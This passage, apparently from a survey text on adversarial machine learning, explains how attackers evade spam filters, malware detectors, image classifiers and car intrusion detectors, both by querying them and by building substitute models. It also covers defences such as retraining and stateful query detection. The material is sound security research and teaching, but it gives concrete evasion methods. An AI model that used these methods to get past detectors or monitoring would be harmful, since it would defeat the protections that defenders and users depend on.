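His preferred input has $u=2$ and $v=6$, and a unit of change costs him 5 for $u$ and 1 for $v$. Per unit of cost, $u$ is worth 1/5 and $v$ is worth 1/4, so he lowers $v$ until the input passes, at a cost of 4 instead of the 5 it would cost to lower $u$. He never needs to change more than one feature, because the others achieve no more for the same cost. The knapsack problem that made the informed spammer's task hard doesn't arise here, because the attacker can change a feature by any amount.

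The search finds each weight within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the attacker chooses, and the number of queries grows only logarithmically with $1/\varepsilon$. Linear classifiers with numerical features are therefore $(1+\varepsilon)$-learnable.

### Linear classifiers with yes-or-no features

Words are either present or absent, so the attacker can't change a message gradually until it crosses the threshold. It can also be hard to find out whether a word matters. In the toy filter, "free" never changes the label, so it has no sign witness. The attacker can confirm this by checking all four messages, since there are only two words. Checking every message is infeasible with thousands of words, and Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a sign witness exists is NP-complete.

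The proof builds a classifier whose weights are whole numbers, except for one feature with a weight between 0 and 1. This feature can change a label only when the weights of the other features present add up to exactly the threshold. Finding out whether that can happen is the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. This problem is NP-complete, so it is hard even for an attacker who knows all the weights.

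If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, he can nevertheless get through with no more than twice the minimum number of changes. He starts with the message that passes and compares it with the one he wants to send. He undoes any difference he can undo without being flagged. He also tries to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and stops when neither step works.

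The attacker stops with at most twice as many changes as he needs. If he had more than twice as many, the strongest change in the smallest set that works would have more effect than his two weakest combined, because both sets are enough to get past the filter. He could then replace those two with that one, so he would not have stopped yet.

The attacker can still end up using more words than necessary. Suppose he must lower a message's score by 10 points, and two words each lower it by 5 while several others each lower it by 3.5. Three of the weaker words lower the score by 10.5. Dropping one of them leaves a reduction of only 7, and replacing two of them with one stronger word leaves only 8.5. He therefore keeps all three, although the two stronger words would have been enough.

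The factor-of-two guarantee applies only to uniform costs. Lowd and Meek did not prove a similar guarantee for yes-or-no features with unequal costs, where the informed attacker's problem is a knapsack problem.

### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters trained on their collection of 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, which calculates its weights from how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which chooses its weights to separate the two classes. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could change only words from one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 dictionary words most common in the training data, and 1,000 random dictionary words. Lowd and Meek measured how much he changed a message by counting the words he added or disguised.

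The basic method would have taken far too many queries, since a single pass over every possible swap, with 100 changes and 23,000 words, needs more than 100 million. The attacker therefore grouped his changes into pairs and tested only those pairs, since at least one pair must be no better than average. He also remembered which changes had already failed.

The table shows the results of 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and list:

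| Word list | Filter | Median cost in words | Median excess over the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | naive Bayes | 23 | 13.6% | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | maximum entropy | 10 | 16.7% | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 10.5% | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 10.8% | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words | naive Bayes | 31 | 12.0% | 23,000 | 755,000 |
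| Random words | maximum entropy | 12 | 15.8% | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The attacker never made more than 50% more changes than the minimum, although the theorem allows 100% more. The minimum seems to depend on the word list. Against naive Bayes, switching from the dictionary to the random words raised the median from 23 word changes to 31, but the excess over the minimum stayed about the same. That fits a minimum based on an informed attacker who is restricted to the same words. An informed attacker who could use everything the filter measures might have needed fewer changes, so the figures probably understate the advantage of full knowledge.

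The figures also leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a sign witness. He could only swap words in the body of the email, and other features sometimes decided the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker could usually start again with a different pair of messages.

### Good words with and without feedback

A spammer who sends millions of messages may prefer one list of words that works for most of them. In their companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many of these "good words" the spammer would need to get half of the currently blocked spam past the same two kinds of filter. They compared *passive* attackers, who guess the words without feedback, with *active* attackers, who send queries to the filter.

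Adding random dictionary words, as spammers had already been doing, made a message look more like spam on average. Adding common English words worked, but the spammer usually needed more than 1,000 of them. The best passive method was to choose words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam, using public collections of each.

The active attacker could stop once he had found enough good words, or he could spend more queries to find the best ones.

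| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The figures for passive attacks overstate how well an attacker would do, because they come from whichever collection of English worked best against each filter. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, while old messages from the discussion network Usenet were the best against maximum entropy and the worst against naive Bayes. A spammer without feedback can't tell which source to use, and with the wrong one he would have needed 257 words instead of 112, or 735 instead of 149.

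The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it was much easier to beat with queries. It relied on more strong weights, each of which helps an attacker who finds it. When it was trained to use smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words to beat it, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

Whether the queries are worth sending depends on the size of the target. A spammer who wants to reach 10 million inboxes can reasonably send 100,000 test messages. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 may be too many.

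Lowd and Meek doubted that a filter could protect itself by sometimes giving wrong answers. If it errs at a fixed rate, the attacker can repeat each query and average the results, and the errors also affect ordinary users.

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Good words found with queries reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on mail that included the attack, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. But the spammer in this test kept using the old word list and didn't query the retrained filter. Retraining makes the spammer's earlier queries useless only if the designer can retrain faster than the spammer can find new words. Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped this was the case.

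### Beyond linear classifiers

An attacker can reasonably try to learn all the parameters of a linear classifier because there are so few. This may be infeasible for more complicated classifiers, but *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can often evade a classifier without doing so. The paper studied classifiers for which either the flagged region or the innocent region is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include every linear classifier, as well as detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything outside a sphere around it.

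Suppose the flagged region is convex and the attacker's cost is the weighted sum of the sizes of his changes to each feature, as in Lowd and Meek's model. The inputs with a cost of at most $C$ form a diamond around his preferred input. With $D$ features, the diamond has $2D$ corners. At each corner, only one feature differs from his preferred input, and the cost is exactly $C$. The attacker queries the corners. If one passes, he can evade the classifier at cost $C$. If all are flagged, everything between them is flagged too, because the region is convex, so he knows that evasion costs more than $C$.

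He can therefore rule out a range of costs with $2D$ queries, then choose a new $C$ and narrow the range again. With 1,000 features and a starting range in which the highest possible cost is 1,024 times the lowest, ten rounds, or at most 20,000 queries, bring him within 1% of the minimum cost. Nelson and colleagues also describe a version whose worst-case number of queries grows more slowly as the attacker seeks more precision, and they prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than $D$ queries. Reverse engineering a convex region, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with $D$.

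Evasion can be exponentially hard too, if the attacker measures cost differently. Suppose that the cost is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. The corners of the diamond no longer tell him enough, because a distance budget describes a ball, and approximating a ball closely takes an enormous number of corners. To guarantee a cost within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum against every classifier with a convex flagged region, he needs at least

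$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. For an attacker who will accept twice the minimum cost, this is about 1.3 million with 100 features and more than $10^{62}$ with 1,000. These are worst cases, and a particular classifier may be much easier to evade.

When the innocent region is the convex one, a method that needs only polynomially many queries exists for both kinds of cost, but the number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$. With 1,000 features, that is on the order of $10^{15}$ queries, more than any real attacker could send.

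Nelson and colleagues are cautious about what their results mean in practice. Their attacker can query any point in the feature space, but a spammer has to send an actual email, and it may be hard to write one with exactly the features he wants. He may not know all the features or see the classifier's answer to every query. They also leave the attacker's secrecy out of their analysis, and they point out that his intentions are easier to infer if he starts from the input he wants to use.

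### How many queries are necessary

These results show how many queries are enough for certain attackers, while *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) examines how many are necessary. Głuch and Urbanke treat white-box and black-box attacks as two ends of a scale, since an attacker with unlimited queries eventually knows the classifier completely.

Their attacker may move each input by at most $\epsilon$. They call the error rate under the best white-box attack the *adversarial risk*. The *query complexity* is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can cause at least half that error rate, with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of training data. The attacker sends all his queries first and then commits to how he will move every possible input. This matches an attacker who uses the answers to train a substitute model and then attacks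 the substitute.

The attacker in this model knows how the data are distributed, the correct label of every input and the algorithm that trained the classifier, and he has unlimited computing power. He does not know the training sample or the outcome of any random choices made in training. If he did, he could train an identical copy without any queries. An attacker who knows less needs at least as many queries as this one.

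The lower bound comes from counting. With $q$ yes-or-no answers there are at most $2^q$ possible sequences of answers, so the attacker can choose among at most $2^q$ plans. If each plan works against only a small share of the classifiers that training could have produced, he needs many plans to cover most of them. Let $s$ be the largest share that any single plan works against, and $\kappa$ the probability of failure he accepts. Then

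$$\text{query complexity}\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

An attacker needs more queries when it is harder to predict where the classifier draws its boundary. Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. If no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, for instance, the attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time.

The first example is the nearest neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The data lie on two parallel lines, one for each class. The boundary between the lines wiggles depending on where the training examples fell, and its shape in one place reveals almost nothing about its shape elsewhere, so the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. The theorem covers an attacker who wants a fixed share of the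 maximum damage. That share depends on the distance between the lines and may be more than half.

A classifier that separated the same two lines with a straight boundary would be far easier to attack. The attacker could find two points on the boundary by repeated halving and draw a line through them, however many training examples the designer had used.

The second example is a small neural network that squares its inputs and has to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one 1.3 times as large as the other, in $d$ dimensions. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which about $d^2$ numbers describe completely, so Głuch and Urbanke expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough to attack it. For a simplified model of the network's errors, they prove that the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to $d$, because the errors could lie in any direction.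 They conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack.

They also prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, an attacker needs more queries to attack a more accurate classifier. In earlier experiments, researchers had trained such a network in 500 dimensions to an estimated error of $10^{-20}$, and an attacker who knew the network could still raise its error to one half with small changes to the inputs. At that error rate, if the chance of a mistake is about equally low at every input the attacker can reach, the theorem gives a lower bound of 64 queries. This bound holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but someone with an ordinary internet connection can easily make 64 queries.

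Attackers learn more from some replies than from others. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves that the minimum number of queries needed to attack a language model is inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals. Halving the information per reply therefore doubles this minimum.

The information in a single answer doesn't determine how many queries an attacker will need, however. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, studied a related problem, in which an attacker looks for any input pattern that sets off a trigger hidden in a classifier. They constructed two families of $H$ possible classifiers in which every query has the same distribution of answers. The best strategy needs a number of queries proportional to $\log H$ in one family and to $H$ in the other. The difference is in how the answers combine. Each new answer rules out a large share of the remaining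 candidates in the first family, but only a few in the second. They confirmed the predicted numbers on trained image classifiers.

### What queries cost against image classifiers

In a *score-based* attack on an image classifier, the attacker sees the probability that the classifier assigns to each label. In a *decision-based* attack, he sees only the label, like a spammer checking whether his mail arrived. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against, since the attacker can tell whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same.

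The first decision-based attack on neural networks needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). *ADBA* (2024) reports an average below 800 queries and a median below 400 on six image classifiers, using only the labels. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that successful attacks of either kind usually take hundreds to thousands of queries.

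Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total is the wrong thing to count. A person who uploads a holiday picture to a social network pays almost nothing for the query, but an attacker who uploads a picture that the filter recognises as forbidden may lose his account. They write the attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all the queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the classifier flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is much larger than $c_0$. They ran five existing attacks against a standard image classifier, treating the label the attacker wanted to avoid as the flagged one. At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. The most economical attack needed a median of only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged. If a website closed an account after ten flagged uploads, the attacker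 would use up 25 accounts on one picture.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by sending more innocent ones. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to do this and cut flagged queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3. Some of the redesigned attacks needed only moderately more unflagged queries. Their most cautious attack under straight-line distance had about 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) proposed attacks that minimise a weighted total of flagged and unflagged queries, whatever their relative weights, instead of concentrating on the flagged ones.

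*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. This is a fair point against inferring from low query counts that real systems are easy to attack. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who sends thousands of test messages, would face the same problem if the email provider were watching for them.

### Detecting the queries

A defender can look for an attack while it is under way by comparing each new query with earlier ones, since an attacker's queries tend to be small variations on a single input. Researchers call this *stateful detection*. The first version compared only queries from the same account, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, reduces each query to a set of short codes and compares them with those of all earlier queries, whoever sent them.

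Comparing queries in this way also catches innocent users. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, and a detector that looks only at similarity may treat them as an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the classifier's probabilities for those queries follow a pattern over time that Lee and colleagues don't expect in the camera's pictures. Their detector found all the attack sequences in their tests with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. It also withstood an existing attack designed to get past stateful detectors.

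A false alarm rate of 6% may still be too high for a large service. If one in every 1,000 query sequences is an attack, the detector could raise about 60 false alarms for each attack it catches, so the provider would need further checks before acting on an alarm.

Attacks that use few queries can be conspicuous in other ways. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, compared score-based attacks that altered pictures of cats until a classifier labelled them as dogs. The two attacks that needed the fewest queries also left the clearest traces in the pictures. For one of them, a simple detector separated altered pictures from originals with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.63 for an attack that needed more queries. At most 19% of the pictures from any attack kept their full effect after being saved as JPEG files.

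To avoid the expense and attention of querying the target classifier, an attacker can do most of the searching on their own substitute model, where nobody counts the queries.

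## Attackers who build a substitute model

An attacker who wants to avoid sending thousands of queries to a hidden classifier can train his own classifier to imitate it. He can read the weights of this *substitute model*, compute an attack on it, and send only the finished message to the hidden classifier. If the message gets through, the attack has *transferred*. His chances of success depend on how closely the substitute resembles the hidden classifier, and therefore on what he knew when he built it.

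### The parts of an attacker's knowledge

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data $\mathcal{D}$, the features $\mathcal{X}$, the learning algorithm $f$ and the trained parameters $w$. An attacker who knows everything has $(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{X},f,w)$. A hat marks each part that an attacker has to replace with his own version. $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is a set of examples he has collected from a similar source, and $\hat{w}$ is the weights he gets by training on them.

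The table lists their cases alongside the two less informed attackers in Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, a study of systems that detect forged messages inside a car.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Type of model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli, white-box | known | known | known | known |
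| Biggio and Roli, grey-box, own data | similar data | known | known | estimated |
| Biggio and Roli, grey-box, own data and model type | similar data | known | guessed | estimated |
| Biggio and Roli, black-box | similar data | partly known | guessed | estimated |
| Longari and colleagues, grey-box | known | known | guessed | estimated |
| Longari and colleagues, black-box | similar data | known | guessed | estimated |

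Longari and colleagues' black-box attacker has the same knowledge as one of Biggio and Roli's grey-box attackers. Longari and colleagues' grey-box attacker has the defender's training data, which none of Biggio and Roli's grey-box attackers has.

NIST keeps the three grades in its 2025 taxonomy. Its black-box attacker may be able to query the model but knows nothing about how the owner trained it. Its grey-box attacker can be anywhere in between, so a reader can't tell from the term alone what he doesn't know. He may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data.

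An attacker can also learn from the classifier's replies. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) lists this feedback as a fifth item of attacker knowledge. How much an attacker can learn from it depends on what the service returns, which varies widely between services.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, such as a list of the features that mattered most to a decision. The attackers in these studies want to copy a model or recover private data rather than evade a classifier, but an evader can use a copied model as a substitute. Oksuz and colleagues object that researchers have used "black-box" both for services that return only a label and for services that return the full gradient. Both kinds hide the parameters, but the gradient of a linear classifier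 is its list of weights, so a single reply reveals everything except the threshold. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

Some services tell a rejected applicant what change would have led to acceptance. Such an explanation gives an attacker an input just across the decision boundary, which the attacker would otherwise have to search for. On a census dataset, attackers who also knew the distribution of each feature used about 1,000 such explanations to build a copy that agreed with the original classifier about 93% of the time.

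A service can't keep attackers from using explanations just by withholding them. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who work out explanations themselves, either from the service's predictions or from a substitute model they have already trained.

### Training the substitute

Biggio and colleagues' less informed attacker knows the features and the type of classifier. He collects examples from a source like the defender's, perhaps by recording network traffic or gathering spam and ordinary mail elsewhere. If he can query the classifier, he sends it these examples and uses its answers as labels. He then trains his substitute, whose score is $\hat g$, and looks for the altered input that the substitute considers most innocent:

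$$\min_{x}\ \hat g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the malicious input he starts from, $d$ measures how far he has changed it, and $d_{\max}$ is the most he is willing to change it. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, by contrast, stops as soon as his message crosses the threshold. Biggio and colleagues advise against stopping there because the designer could defeat the attack by moving the threshold slightly. Going further past the threshold also helps when the attacker has estimated it slightly wrong.

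In the two-word filter example, a spammer who collects his own labeled messages can evade the filter without querying it. Suppose he collects 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and finds "meeting" in 13 of the spam messages and 86 of the legitimate ones. A naive Bayes filter trained on these messages estimates that adding "meeting" lowers a message's log-odds of being spam by 3.72. The true figure for the plain filter is 4.39, but he only needs to know which word to add to get his "free" messages through.

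The same substitute misleads the attacker when he faces the adversary-aware filter. He trained it on unaltered mail with the true labels, so it resembles the filter of a designer who expects no attack. When he adds "meeting" to all his mail, the aware filter catches 80% of it, as its designer intended. If he instead labels his examples by sending them to the filter, he finds that it passes messages with "free" alone, so he leaves those unchanged. Training on the classifier's own labels gives an attacker information about the rule it uses, rather than about the task.

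The substitute is least reliable where it has seen few examples. An attacker who only follows its score downhill may end up with an input unlike anything in his data, and the real classifier may treat it quite differently. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term to the attacker's objective:

$$\min_x\ \hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{innocent}}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

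The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to a known innocent example $x_i$. The attacker has $n$ such examples, $h$ sets how near $x$ must be to count as close, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight he gives to being close to them. This is called *mimicry*. It usually requires more changes, but it keeps $x$ in a region where both models had plenty of training data.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

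Suppose $g$ is the hidden classifier's score and it flags inputs with a positive score. The attacker moves his input a short distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the substitute's score fastest, which is opposite to the gradient $\nabla\hat g$. The hidden classifier's score then changes by approximately

$$g(x')-g(x)\approx-\,\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker who knows the hidden classifier can follow its own gradient, so his angle is zero and the cosine is 1. For everyone else, the cosine is the share of that effect he achieves with a move of the same length.

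For the linear classifier that flags an input when $4u+v>10$, the best move of length 1 lowers the score by 4.12. If the attacker's substitute has weights 3 and 2 instead of 4 and 1, the move it recommends lowers the score by 3.88, or 94% as much. If the weights are 1 and 4, he has mixed up the important and unimportant features, and the score falls by 1.94. He can still get through by moving about twice as far as the best move would require, if his budget allows it. If the weights are −1 and 4, the substitute's gradient is at right angles to the classifier's, so his move doesn't change the score.

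Two models often have similar gradients because they learned the same task from similar data. If "meeting" is rare in spam and common in ordinary mail, almost any filter trained on a decent sample will treat it as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The substitute's gradient only needs to point in roughly the same direction as the original's near the inputs the attacker wants to disguise.

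*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies both factors in the formula as conditions for transfer, namely how well the two models' gradients line up and how large the target's gradients are. Other researchers had already seen that models which share adversarial examples tend to have aligned gradients. The paper connects the size of the gradients to the complexity of the model. A very flexible model can fit its training examples by changing its score sharply between neighbouring inputs, so an attacker can shift the score a lot with a small change to the input. Designers had tried to limit this effect by penalising large gradients during training. Similarly, on a smaller scale, attackers needed more words to beat Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter after it had been trained to use smaller weights.

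The formula holds only for small changes to the input. A score can be nearly flat around an input but drop steeply a little further away, so a small gradient can make the classifier look safer than it is. This happened in the earliest experiment below.

### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested how an attacker's knowledge affects detectors of malicious PDF files. They repeatedly split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files at random into halves for training and testing. Each feature was the number of times one of about 100 keywords occurs in the file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF can break it, but adding one is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version. The attacker could therefore only raise the counts, by up to 50 in total.

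The informed attacker knew the trained detector. The other attacker knew the features and the type of detector, and labelled 100 files of his own by querying the trained detector. Each detector used a threshold at which it flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

The informed attacker almost always got past a linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so he kept adding the keyword whose weight moved the score furthest toward harmless, usually the one that marks files arranged for fast viewing on the web. The attacker who built a substitute model succeeded only slightly less often, using a fifth as much data as the designer.

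The attacker's 100 queries were also ordinary files rather than variations on the file he wanted to disguise, so a detector that looks for near-duplicates would have found little. Biggio and colleagues got similar results when the attacker sent no queries and used the true labels instead, because the detectors classified almost every file correctly. The queries would have mattered more against an adversary-aware detector, which departs from the true labels on purpose.

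Neural networks at first seemed much more secure than the support vector machines, even against the informed attacker, but only because the attack was weak. Their scores were almost flat away from the boundary, so for many malicious files the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. Adding the mimicry term, which pulled the modified files towards harmless ones, let the attacker evade the networks far more often.

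The experiment gave the less informed attacker one advantage by drawing his 100 files from the same collection as the designer's. A criminal who gathers his own files can't count on such a close match.

These detectors existed only in the laboratory, but in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate, a detector that was running online. They note that an attacker rarely has full knowledge of such a system but can learn a good deal about it from various sources. They drew up a taxonomy of evasion strategies for these conditions and adapted existing algorithms to it. Even simple attacks substantially lowered PDFrate's scores and accuracy.

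Šrndić and Laskov also tested the defence originally proposed for PDFrate and found that it worked only if the attack exactly matched the one it was designed to stop. The adversary-aware toy filter has the same weakness. In his doctoral thesis, Šrndić concludes that an attacker who can manipulate only part of the features can still make malware look harmless to the classifier.

### Forged messages in a car

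Longari and colleagues found a much wider gap between informed and uninformed attackers. The control units in a car exchange messages over a shared network with no authentication, so a device that an attacker controls can pose as the speed sensor or the gearbox. Intrusion detectors learn normal traffic and raise an alarm when a message differs too much from it. Longari and colleagues tested six of these detectors. Two were autoencoders, which compress the traffic and try to rebuild it, and four were predictors, which forecast the next message from the previous ones.

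The experiments used more than two hours of recorded driving with five kinds of artificial attack, and a second collection of real attacks staged on a moving car. The attacker nudged the forged signals towards what a detector would expect. In the white-box runs, he computed these changes on the detector itself. In the grey-box runs, he trained a substitute of a different design on the detector's own training data, and in the black-box runs he trained it on separate traffic of the same kind. He sent no queries to the detector in the grey-box or black-box runs.

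The table gives the average fall in the share of forged messages detected, in percentage points:

| Attack method | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps that shrink as they go | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Steps of a set length along the gradient | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool, which jumps to just past the estimated boundary | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Knowing the exact detector helped attackers three times as much as using any substitute. Having the detector's training data helped them barely more than having similar data, and Longari and colleagues conclude that an attacker with only the training data is in nearly the same position as one with no information.

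Part of the gap probably arises because all three methods stop as soon as the model they run on accepts the message. This is enough when they run on the detector itself, but on a substitute it leaves no margin for differences between the two models, the mistake Biggio and colleagues warned against. DeepFool made the largest changes of the three methods and transferred best. An attacker who kept changing the message past the substitute's threshold might have closed some of the gap, although larger changes also do more to spoil the forged message.

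Longari and colleagues also report that a substitute of the same design as the detector had no noticeable advantage when the training data differed. Their results for messages with random values support this. DeepFool on one predictor cut detection by 21 points when the detector had the same design and by 19 to 23 points when it was one of the other three predictors. But their average across attacks hides a large effect of design for forgeries that gradually drive a signal down to zero. For these, substitutes of three different designs cut detection by 34 to 42 points when the detector shared their design, and by 16 to 22 points when it was another predictor.

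Secrecy also protected some detectors more than others. The four predictors caught between 45% and 49% of forged messages under white-box attack and between 62% and 64% under black-box attack. CANdito, the more complex of the autoencoders, caught 71% under white-box attack and 73% under black-box attack, so keeping it secret made little difference.

In one of the two staged attacks on a real car, a simple substitute trained on separate data cut detection by about 85 points for every detector except CANdito, as much as full knowledge of the simple detector did. In the other attack, the substitute did not reduce detection. Longari and colleagues point out that the signals in these recordings are almost constant, so all the detectors may have learned nearly the same rule.

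In some runs the altered messages were caught more often than the originals. Longari and colleagues suggest that changes computed on the wrong model can make an attack more conspicuous. This is plausible, but the largest increases in detection, of about 17 points, occurred in runs where the average change to the messages rounds to zero, so something other than the attack probably caused them.

Getting past the detector sometimes gained the attacker little. When he was forging a single signal, the algorithm sometimes pushed it back to the value the real sensor would have sent, so the detector accepted the message but the car behaved as if nobody had attacked it. A count of evasions includes these cases, although Dalvi and colleagues' cost term rules them out.

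Messages on this network also move too fast for an attacker to compute changes in real time. Longari and colleagues tested whether he could prepare a sequence in advance and wait for a suitable moment to send it. For two of the twelve message types they studied, this worked reliably, with a 95% success rate when about 38 preceding messages matched the original situation. For the other ten, it worked only when the preceding traffic was almost identical to what he had prepared for, which was rare.

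### When the attacker wants a particular answer

An attacker who wants to move a prediction to a chosen value needs a more accurate substitute than a spammer, who only needs his message to fall on the right side of a threshold. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) studied this problem in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, for models that give a probability distribution over possible answers instead of a single answer.

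In the main example, a winery declares slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency, which uses a small neural network to predict quality from 11 measurements. Accurate measurements would give a bottle a rating of about 1.4, but the winery wants the agency to predict 3. If the winery has full knowledge of the network, it can reach this target by changing the measurements by a straight-line distance of 0.5.

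Arce and colleagues then took away one part of the winery's knowledge at a time. The winery did almost as well as with full knowledge when it had all the training data but didn't know the network's architecture. When it knew only the seven most informative measurements, it missed the target by 0.43 on average. It missed by 0.73 with a third of the training data, and by 1.36 with only the seven least informative measurements. They describe the last attack as still reasonably effective, but it leaves the bottle priced not far above its honest price.

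They also considered a winery that wants to change the whole distribution, so that the agency expects a better wine and is less certain about it. Only the attacker with the least informative measurements did markedly worse than the fully informed attacker. For small changes, the attacker with the seven best measurements did better than the fully informed one.

Knowing less hurt the attacker more in a simpler test, on a linear model with two inputs. The attacker had different data from the same source as the defender's, and he made different assumptions about the parameters before seeing any data. He did about as well as the informed attacker with small changes, but much worse with changes larger than about 0.3. That is roughly the distance at which the informed attacker reaches his target and stops. The other attacker probably stops in the wrong place, where his own model puts the target.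 When the aim was to make the model less certain without moving its average prediction, the less informed attacker never succeeded, however large a change he made. Arce and colleagues had used only ten observations when they ran this test for the informed attacker, and two samples of ten can easily lead to different conclusions about where a model should be uncertain.

The two results don't support a general rule about how much grey-box attackers lose. The winery lost little when it lacked the architecture but a lot when it lacked the right features. In the linear example, the same kind of ignorance completely ruined one attack and weakened the other only at larger changes.

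An attacker who is unsure of the model need not bet on a single substitute. Arce and colleagues propose that he list several candidate models $M_1,\dots,M_K$, give each a probability $p_k$, and attack the weighted average of their predictions:

$$\pi(y\mid x')=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\pi(y\mid x',M_k)$$

An attacker can assign probabilities to what the designer might have built. If he can see some of the real model's answers, he can update the probabilities with each one. This is adversarial risk analysis done by the attacker instead of the designer.

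### What real attackers are known to do

In all these experiments the uninformed attacker is skilled enough to train a model and follow its gradient, and he usually has data from the same source as the defender. The real spammers that Biggio and Roli describe used methods that need no substitute model. They misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones guessed at random from a vocabulary. Adding random dictionary words backfired in Lowd and Meek's tests, so at least some spammers were using a method that a little feedback would have led them to drop.

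Spammers didn't need such knowledge to move to image spam either. At each stage they found something the filter did not measure, which they could do without knowing its weights. Filter makers eventually trained classifiers on the images' visual features, and image spam has since declined.

Real attackers don't have to be skilled either. Biggio and Roli point to phishing kits, which automatically break into legitimate websites and hide fraudulent pages there, and to an underground economy that makes such tools profitable. One capable programmer can work out an evasion and sell it to thousands of people who know nothing about the classifier. Estimating the typical attacker's knowledge from only the people who send the messages would therefore understate the danger.

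Some attackers have better access than a "black-box" attacker would. If a classifier runs on the user's own computer, an attacker can install it and take it apart. An insider, or someone who has bought stolen files, may have the training data or the model itself. Longari and colleagues treat their white-box attacker as such a person.

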